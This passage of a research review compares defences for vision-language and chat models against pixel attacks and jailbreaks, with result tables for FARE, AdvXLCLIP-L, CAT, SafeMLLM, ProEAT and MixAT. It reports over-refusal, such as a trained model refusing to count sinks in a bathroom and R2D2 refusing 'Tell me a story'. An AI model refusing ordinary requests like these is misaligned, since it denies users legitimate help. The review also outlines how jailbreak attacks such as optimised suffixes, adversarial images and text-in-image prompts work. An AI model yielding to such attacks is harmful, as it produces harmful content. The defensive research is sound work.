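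The protection did carry over to attacks designed on another model. OpenFlamingo also uses CLIP's encoder but has a different language model. Images designed to fool OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score on the COCO dataset from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5. With FARE² in LLaVA, the score on these images was 115.9. The shared encoder probably explains why the attack transferred so well to the original LLaVA, whereas images designed to fool ALBEF hardly affected TCL.

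### Encoders trained on attacks from the start

FARE's requirement that features stay close to CLIP's may limit how robust the encoder can become. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) dropped this requirement in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They trained LLaVA to use features from encoders that other researchers had already trained on attacked images.

Malik and colleagues' main encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, learned to match attacked images with text on a very large web collection. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had similar pretraining, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet classification. A smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, had adversarial training only on ImageNet. They compared these encoders with FARE and with Sim-CLIP, a similar method, both trained at 4/255.

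A new encoder can be tested before LLaVA is trained with it. A single linear layer is fitted to convert the encoder's features into CLIP's, and the converted features are then tested on image classification under attack. The AdvXL encoders did well on this test and the ImageNet-only encoders did poorly, which correctly predicted their ranking inside LLaVA. The test takes far less computation than training LLaVA.

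The attacks on LLaVA had full access to the model and could change each colour value by up to 4/255 or 8/255. At 8/255, Malik and colleagues also ran a stronger series of attacks, in which later attacks targeted images on which earlier ones had failed. The table gives results for this strongest test, with caption scores averaged over COCO and Flickr30k and VQA accuracies averaged over four datasets. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100. "Adversarial tuning" means that LLaVA itself was also trained on attacked images.

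| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | VQA, clean | VQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
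| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Original CLIP, adversarial tuning | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 |

Malik and colleagues report that AdvXLCLIP-L outperformed FARE under the strongest attack by an average of 28 CIDEr points on captions and 11.7 percentage points on VQA. Under a single attack at 8/255, its lead on VQA was smaller, at 6.6 points.

FARE's caption score fell from 39.0 under the single attack to 13.0 under the stronger series of attacks. Both tests allowed the same pixel changes, so the weaker test greatly overestimated FARE's robustness. The scores under the strongest attack may also be too high, since a better search might find more failures.

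Malik and colleagues conclude that the critical factor is large-scale adversarial pretraining on both images and text. Their results are consistent with this but don't separate the effect of scale from that of text. ViT-B/16 trained without text, but it is also smaller and trained on much less data.

AdvXLCLIP-L did better than the larger AdvXL encoders on both clean and attacked images, even though it skipped the ImageNet stage. That stage probably removed details that matter for captioning and question answering but not for classification, much as TeCoA's training seems to do.

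### Adversarial training after the encoder

Malik and colleagues next trained LLaVA itself on attacked photographs. For each image and instruction, they used three PGD steps that changed each pixel by up to 4/255 to make the correct response less likely. They then trained the connecting network and the language model to give that response anyway. They call this end-to-end training, but the version that worked best left the vision encoder frozen.

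With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this raised scores under the strongest attack by another 1.9 CIDEr points on captioning and 4.3 percentage points on VQA, and lowered scores on clean images by 4.0 CIDEr points and 2.5 percentage points. Malik and colleagues call the loss on clean images minimal. That seems fair for VQA, but for captioning the loss was about twice the gain under attack.

With the original CLIP encoder, the same training made the model worse on both clean and attacked images. On clean images, the caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and VQA accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strongest attack, both scores were zero.

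Malik and colleagues suggest that fragile visual features disrupt the link between image and language. This could happen if the attacked features contain so little reliable information about the photograph that the language model learns to rely less on the image. It would then do worse on clean photographs too.

This result is relevant to VILLA, which also trains the layers after a frozen encoder that has had no adversarial training. VILLA did not lose clean accuracy, probably because its perturbations were much milder than the feature changes a pixel attack causes. But the result suggests that replacing those perturbations with real pixel attacks would not have made VILLA robust while its encoder stayed frozen. UNITER and LLaVA differ enough that this would need testing.

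When Malik and colleagues also updated the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder during adversarial tuning, the caption score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. The best approach in their experiments was to make the encoder robust first, then freeze it and train the rest of the model.

They also measured how much an attack changed the visual features after the connecting network. The cosine similarity between the features of a clean image and its attacked version was 0.53 with the original CLIP and about 0.95 with AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial tuning. This is direct evidence that a pixel attack changes the robust model's visual features much less.

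Random noise can partly reverse an attack. When Malik and colleagues added noise to attacked images before passing them to the original CLIP, the similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and LLaVA's accuracy rose from near zero to roughly that of the robust models. The improvement remained when the attacker planned for random noise, but not when they could adapt fully to the defence. Noise may help against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but it can't replace a robust encoder.

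### The price in clean accuracy

Several researchers have tried to improve on FARE by combining its stable features with information from text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced DAFT in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. DAFT keeps FARE's loss and adds a second one, which trains the encoder to place an attacked photograph closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch.

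In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead trained two encoders at once, one with TeCoA's loss and one with FARE's. Each encoder also learned to match some of the other's outputs on clean images. The final encoder, called CARE, is a running average of the two encoders' weights.

The table shows how many points of VQA v2 accuracy LLaVA-1.5 lost on clean images and gained under attack at 4/255 when each method's encoder replaced the original.

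| Method | Clean accuracy lost | Attacked accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| FARE² | 2.8 | 23.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 6.2 | 30.5 |
| CARE⁴ | 8.2 | 34.8 |
| DAFT | 10.0 | 33.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 11.3 | 31.7 |

The two FARE rows show the trade-off most directly. Doubling the training limit lowered clean accuracy by another 3.4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 7.5 points.

DAFT's loss of clean accuracy looks large partly because Wang and colleagues trained it on COCO, a smaller dataset than ImageNet. When they also trained FARE on COCO, it lost 9.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 31.5 points under attack. With the same training data, DAFT therefore scored 1.5 points higher than FARE under attack and 0.9 points lower on clean images. That is a small improvement for a test of 1,000 samples, although DAFT was also ahead on most of the other datasets.

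CARE's advantage is clearer. It beat FARE⁴ by 4.3 points under attack at 4/255 and by 5.6 points at 2/255, but lost 2.0 points more than FARE⁴ on clean images. CARE lowered average clean accuracy on VQA v2 and TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, from 55.8% to 45.0%, and raised average accuracy on attacked images from zero to 23.0%.

Clean accuracy falls more when small details matter. FARE⁴ lowered it by a quarter on TextVQA, from 37.1% to 27.6%, but by only about a twelfth on VQA v2. FARE's objective may explain some of this difference. Suppose two photographs differ only in faint details, and a third image lies within the allowed distance of both. Training pulls the third image's features towards the original features of both photographs. If those are far apart, the training loss can't be low for both, so the encoder has to become less sensitive to the details that separate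 them.

Clean accuracy doesn't fall on every test. CARE⁴ classified 78.1% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, against 74.9% for the original CLIP. However, CARE was trained on labelled ImageNet images, while the original CLIP had no training specific to that dataset. On 13 other classification datasets, CARE averaged 62.2% and CLIP 73.1%, so testing on ImageNet alone would have missed the drop in accuracy.

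Training with more detailed text can reduce this drawback. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) had a model write a detailed caption for each ImageNet photograph. Their method, QT-AFT, searches for pixel changes that move the image's features away from both the original features and the caption, then trains the encoder to resist them. With a medium-sized CLIP encoder, QT-AFT averaged 51.6% accuracy on clean images and 25.8% under attack at 4/255 across 16 other datasets, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE.

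With the larger encoder that LLaVA uses, QT-AFT scored 57.2% on clean images and FARE scored 54.5%. Under attack, FARE was slightly ahead, by 25.5% to 24.7%, but only because of PCAM, a medical dataset with two possible answers. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM with and without the attack, which suggests that it gave nearly the same answer every time. Without PCAM, QT-AFT would have been ahead under attack by about 0.8 points. Average accuracy under attack can evidently favour a model that gives nearly the same answer whatever the image.

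### How this compares with perturbed features

VILLA raised UNITER-base's clean VQA accuracy by 0.89 points, while the encoders in the table above lowered LLaVA's by 2.8 to 11.3 points. The models and training differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results may have opposite signs because pixel training changes the encoder, while VILLA keeps its detector frozen. Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem shows that a model can have to give up useful but fragile information to resist an attack. VILLA's frozen detector keeps all its information available, and the small perturbations do little to train the later layers to ignore it.

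Whether a robust encoder is worth the lower accuracy on unattacked images depends partly on how common attacks are. On the VQA v2 figures, replacing the original encoder with FARE⁴ would raise average accuracy only if more than about 17% of the images were attacked at 4/255. For AdvXLCLIP-L, the threshold is about 9%, based on Malik and colleagues' average VQA scores under their strongest attack. When a single successful attack could do serious harm, average accuracy is a poor guide, and a robust encoder may be worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

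A robust encoder can also lose much less clean performance than FARE does. AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of Malik and colleagues' main encoder, had an average clean caption score of 100.0, almost the same as the original CLIP's 100.3, and still scored 44.2 under the strongest attack. This result mainly required a larger encoder and far more adversarial pretraining.

Clean accuracy and resistance to attack can rise together. *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020) augmented the training data of an older VQA model based on region features with adversarial images and questions that kept their original meaning. The model became more accurate on VQA v2 and more resistant to attacks. A gain in clean accuracy like VILLA's is therefore compatible with robustness to attacks but isn't evidence of it.

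## Can perturbed token embeddings prepare multimodal chat models for jailbreak attacks?

Some attackers want a chat model to produce harmful text rather than a wrong answer. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. If the model accepts images, the attacker can use the image, the text or both.

Several groups have perturbed embeddings during training to help chat models resist jailbreaks. They tested the models with attacks on actual text and images, which the VILLA paper did not do.

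### Continuous adversarial training

Embedding-space adversarial training began with text-only language models. An earlier defence, R2D2, trained a model on harmful requests followed by a suffix of tokens chosen to make the model comply. Finding each suffix took 2,570 passes through the network. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings of the request instead and takes 20 passes.

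FreeLB and VILLA search for a perturbation that makes the right answer less likely. CAT searches for one that makes a particular harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Leaving out the weights and cut-offs, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(c\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid u)\big]$$

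Here x is the embeddings of a harmful request, r is a refusal and c is the start of a harmful answer. The perturbation δ* is the one within the radius that makes c most likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary requests u with good answers y, because a model could otherwise minimise its loss by refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with real text attacks on 40 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of an optimised suffix fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, and that of an attack that searches for natural-looking wordings fell from 65% to zero. A third attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the whole request. Its success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B and stayed at 40% on Phi-3-Mini.

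The perturbations caused most of this protection, at least against suffixes. With a variant of CAT, the suffix attack's success rate on the small model Gemma fell from 70% to 17.5%. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same training without perturbations, the rate fell by 2.5 points, or one request in 40.

The coverage condition can't explain this result, because the attacks lay outside the region used in training. On Mistral, the radius was 5% of the average length of a token embedding. Swapping in even a near-synonym can move an embedding several times as far, and no perturbation of the existing tokens can add a suffix. Perhaps the model learned to refuse harmful requests more firmly in general, including outside the radius. Fu and Wang's proof doesn't cover PAIR's complete rewrites either, because it concerns attacks on the end of a prompt.

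Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, so this is weak support for using embedding attacks as a substitute for real ones. When they removed the limit on the embedding attack's radius, it broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones.

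Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. The version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses PGD to perturb the vectors passed between transformer layers, within a fixed radius, and trains the model to give a harmless answer despite the change.

### How SafeMLLM replaces an attacked image

Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, extended the approach to models that take images. Their method, SafeMLLM, removes the image from the harmful training examples and places eight free vectors before the text of the request and eight after it. The first eight stand in for an adversarial image, which these models receive before the text, and the last eight stand in for an adversarial suffix.

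VILLA makes small changes to the vectors of a real photograph and question. SafeMLLM's vectors start as the embeddings of random words, and 40 gradient steps then move them without any projection back to a radius. They don't have to stay near a real image or sentence. For each batch of four harmful requests, the search looks for one set of vectors that makes the model comply with all four. It minimises

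$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{n}\Big[\log p(c_n)+\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p(c_n)-\log p(r_n)\big)\Big]$$

where both probabilities depend on the request and the free vectors, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term makes compliance likely. The second, with a weight λ of 0.1, makes compliance more likely than refusal.

Suppose the log-probabilities are −6 for compliance and −3 for refusal. The attack loss is 6 + 0.1 × 3.05, or about 6.3. If the search changes them to −2 and −5, the loss falls to about 2.0, and the model will probably comply.

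Training then holds the vectors fixed and changes the model. The defence loss is the same formula with compliance and refusal swapped, so in this example it starts at 5 + 0.1 × 3.05, or about 5.3. Both terms are useful here too, because the second depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, and training can reduce it while making both answers very unlikely. When Yin and colleagues trained with that term alone, the model often produced strings of meaningless fragments.

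A utility loss preserves ordinary behaviour. It trains the model to answer harmless questions about real images:

$$L_{\text{utility}}=-\sum_j \log p(y_j\mid I_j,q_j)$$

where I is an image, q a question and y the reference answer. The whole training set contained only 100 harmful requests and 500 ordinary image-question pairs, and training took about four hours on one processor.

SafeMLLM keeps the vision encoder frozen and trains small additions to the weights of the language model and of the network that connects it to the encoder. The free vectors bypass the encoder and the connecting network, so the defence loss can change only the language model. The connecting network learns only from the utility loss.

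Yin and colleagues also tried optimising a real image during training instead of eight free vectors. On LLaVA-13B, this increased the time per update from 39 seconds to 264, largely because LLaVA represents an image with 576 vectors. Both versions reduced the success rate of a later image attack on that model to zero. On LLaVA-7B, the attack succeeded on 5% of requests after training with the real image and 6% after training with the free vectors, a difference of one request in 100. Latent adversarial training was slower than SafeMLLM and slightly less effective, with attack success rates of 10% on the 7B model and 3% on the 13B model.

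### Tests on real images and text

Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM on the smaller and larger versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA against six attacks. Two of the attacks optimise an image, and two optimise text. The other two, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, put harmful words in the image and add a harmless-sounding instruction.

The main baseline for ordinary safety training was VLGuard, which fine-tunes a model on harmful images and questions with safe answers but does not search for perturbations. Its developers had released only LLaVA versions, so the table gives separate averages for the two LLaVA models. All figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

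| Attack | Six models: no defence | CAT | SafeMLLM | LLaVA: no defence | VLGuard | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised image (ImgJP) | 64.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 67.0 | 62.0 | 3.0 |
| Optimised image (VAA) | 35.8 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 48.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 59.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Optimised wording (AutoDAN) | 81.2 | 26.0 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 0.5 |
| Words in image (FigStep) | 35.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
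| Words in image (MM-SafetyBench) | 16.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

VLGuard worked about as well as SafeMLLM against attacks that put words in images, but poorly against most of the optimised attacks. On LLaVA-7B, the ImgJP attack succeeded more often with VLGuard (88%) than without it (75%). Safety training on ordinary examples evidently does little against an attacker who can search for weaknesses.

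For the results in the CAT column, Yin and colleagues applied CAT to the language model alone, without images, then reconnected it to the vision encoder. The training still cut the success rate of the ImgJP attack by more than two-thirds.

They also removed parts of SafeMLLM and repeated the ImgJP attack on the three 13B models:

| Training | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65 | 85 | 59 |
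| SafeMLLM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the vectors in front | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| Without the vectors at the end | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Without the comparison of compliance and refusal | 23 | 18 | 0 |

Removing the vectors in front weakened the protection more than removing those at the end, as one would expect if the front vectors prepare the model for attacked images. But on InstructBLIP, training with only the vectors at the end still reduced the attack's success from 85% to 23%, so much of the protection doesn't require anything that imitates an image.

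Yin and colleagues did not test SafeMLLM with both sets of vectors removed. That test would show how much protection comes from refusal training alone. The Gemma experiment suggests that refusal training alone gives very little protection against suffixes, but that experiment used a different model and training loss.

### Why a frozen encoder can be enough

SafeMLLM's success is compatible with Malik and colleagues' finding that adversarial training of LLaVA failed when its original CLIP encoder stayed frozen, because the tasks differ. A model can refuse a harmful request written in the text without using the image, but to name the colour of a surfboard it needs correct information from the image, which an attacked encoder may no longer supply.

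Attacks that put the request in the image are also compatible with a weak encoder. These attacks need the model to read the words, so the encoder has to pass them to the language model, which then has the information it needs to refuse.

SafeMLLM's tests support a narrower claim than general robustness to attacked images. Yin and colleagues measured whether attacks produced harmful answers and how good the model's ordinary answers were on unattacked images. They did not test whether the model still describes an attacked photograph correctly. It probably doesn't do so reliably, since the encoder is unchanged.

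The transfer from embeddings to inputs is real within that narrower claim. The attackers changed pixels and words that the training had never used, and their success rates fell by far more than chance could explain. This protection isn't guaranteed, though, because the training doesn't cover every input an attacker could produce. The free vectors used in training can take values that no image would produce, but an attacked image gives LLaVA 72 times as many vectors as SafeMLLM places in front of the request.

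### How strong were the attacks?

The two image attacks and two text attacks were demanding tests. They were white-box, meaning the attacker had the model's weights and gradients, and Yin and colleagues ran them against each model after it had been trained rather than reusing images or suffixes that had fooled the original. The image attacks could also change the pixels without limit. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench were black-box attacks, which use no information about the model's internals.

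The researchers ran all six attacks with the settings from the original attack papers and did not adapt them to exploit features of SafeMLLM. For ImgJP, VAA and GCG, they optimised a single image or suffix for each model and used it with every request. A score of zero out of 100 may therefore reflect one failed search rather than 100 independent failures. Repeated searches, or a separate search for each request, would be a stronger test.

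*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that tests using fixed attacks, or attacks with little computation, make robust defences look deceptively easy to build. It recommends testing with strong attacks adapted to each defence, and with human attackers as well. In the image domain, for example, FARE scored much lower under Malik and colleagues' strongest attacks.

### Training the layer between vision and language

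*E²AT* (2025) presents a related defence, which its results tables call ProEAT. It concentrates on the projector, the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. The search changes pixels, by up to 8/255, to move the projector's output as far as possible. Training then makes the output more stable:

$$L_{\text{projector}}=\big\|F_p(x_{\text{adv}})-F_p(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where F_p(x) is the projector's output for an image x. This resembles FARE's loss, but trains the projector instead of the encoder. A second stage trains the projector and the language model together on attacked images and optimised text suffixes. ProEAT therefore perturbs real inputs rather than embeddings, although it measures some of the damage in embedding space.

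The average success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 45.2% to 5.4% on LLaVA, from 26.6% to 0.2% on the smaller Bunny model, and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2. LLaVA's accuracy on a general image-question test rose from 54.5% to 57.7%, but mPLUG-Owl2's fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

*E²AT* also claims that training the projector helps more than training the encoder, as FARE does. But the comparison used attacks that put harmful content visibly in the image, while FARE was designed to protect against faint pixel changes. The comparison is therefore a poor test of which component to train against faint pixel changes.

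One version replaced the search for suffix tokens with a search over text embeddings. Attacks on it had an average success rate of 12%, compared with 7% for the version trained on real suffixes, and it was less accurate on ordinary questions (54.1% versus 57.7%). FigStep succeeded against it 41% of the time, more than the 36% on untreated LLaVA. This would be evidence against embedding perturbations, but the measurements are too inconsistent to settle the question. For what appears to be the same suffix-trained LLaVA, *E²AT* reports FigStep success rates of 4%, 7% and 18% in different tables.

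The researchers also tested LLaVA against three attacks they call adaptive. Success rates fell from 68–100% to 2–8%. However, the attacks are existing methods, one of which ProEAT uses in training, and the paper does not describe adapting them to the defence.

ProEAT had weaker results in a later test. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a Qwen model that accepts images and audio. The success rate of attacks using text and images fell from 51.2% to 22.0% on one benchmark and from 29.7% to 19.2% on another. SPA-VL, which trains the model to prefer safe answers without searching for attacks, had lower rates on both, at 15.0% and 11.7%.

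The Qwen model, the attacks and the implementation all differed from those in *E²AT*, so Yu and colleagues did not show that the original figures were wrong. But near-zero success rates on one set of models and attacks evidently don't guarantee similar protection on other models and attacks. ProEAT did reduce the success of attacks using text and audio, from 23.2% to 5.6% on one benchmark and from 39.8% to 28.0% on another, although its published training uses only images and text. This is more evidence that models can learn a general tendency to refuse that applies to other kinds of input.

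### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses more readily can also refuse harmless questions, which is called over-refusal. When Yin and colleagues removed SafeMLLM's utility loss, one model refused to say how many sinks were in a bathroom, saying it could not encourage "unsafe behavior". Scores for ordinary answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 7.34 to 1.97 on InstructBLIP-13B and from 6.81 to 2.10 on MiniGPT-4-13B, but barely changed on LLaVA-13B.

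With the utility loss, SafeMLLM kept most of the models' usefulness. On MM-Vet, a set of 217 image questions, total scores rose slightly on five of the six models and fell from 29.8 to 29.1 on InstructBLIP-7B. But InstructBLIP-7B's score for reading text in images fell much more, from 22.6 to 13.5, while its score for generating language rose from 17.6 to 26.3. GPT-4 wrote the detailed answers in the utility examples, so training on them may have improved the model's writing enough to offset the drop in reading.

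Standard tests can miss over-refusal if they don't present questions in chat format. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore put 5,700 multiple-choice knowledge questions in that format. The original Zephyr-7B refused none of them, the version trained on perturbed embeddings refused 217, and the R2D2 version refused 308. R2D2 also refused "Tell me a story" but accepted the request when it began with "Could you please". Its harmful training examples were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to treat a command as a sign of danger.

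The choice of refusals used in training also matters. ProEAT first trained LLaVA to give one fixed apology to every harmful request. The model began to apologise in response to legitimate questions too, and its accuracy was 50.5%. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, its accuracy was 57.7%. SafeMLLM also uses varied refusals, whereas CAT uses a single sentence.

*MixAT* (2025) tests language models for both problems. It counts a model as failing on a harmful request if any of several attacks succeeds, which is closer to facing an attacker who can keep trying. It also includes XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

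| Model and training | Requests broken by at least one attack | XSTest score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no defence | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Latent training, KL version | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Latent training, SFT version | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 82.5 | 48.4 |

CAT did badly on both measures here. On Llama 3, it halved the XSTest score and left more than four-fifths of the harmful requests open to at least one attack. Most of the successful attacks reworded the request, as in the original tests. Of the two versions of latent training, the one that resisted more attacks also refused far more harmless questions.

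The method in *MixAT* first rewords the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording, so the training perturbations are closer to the sentences an attacker would use. On Zephyr, it did better than CAT on both measures, which suggests that much of CAT's weakness comes from perturbing only the original wording. But the drawback remained on Llama 3, where *MixAT* reports an XSTest score of 40.0 for the combined method, lower than CAT's.

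Yin and colleagues did not run a comparable test on SafeMLLM. Their usefulness tests contain ordinary image questions, most of which are clearly harmless. A model could do well on them and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as explaining how to sharpen the kitchen knife in a photograph.
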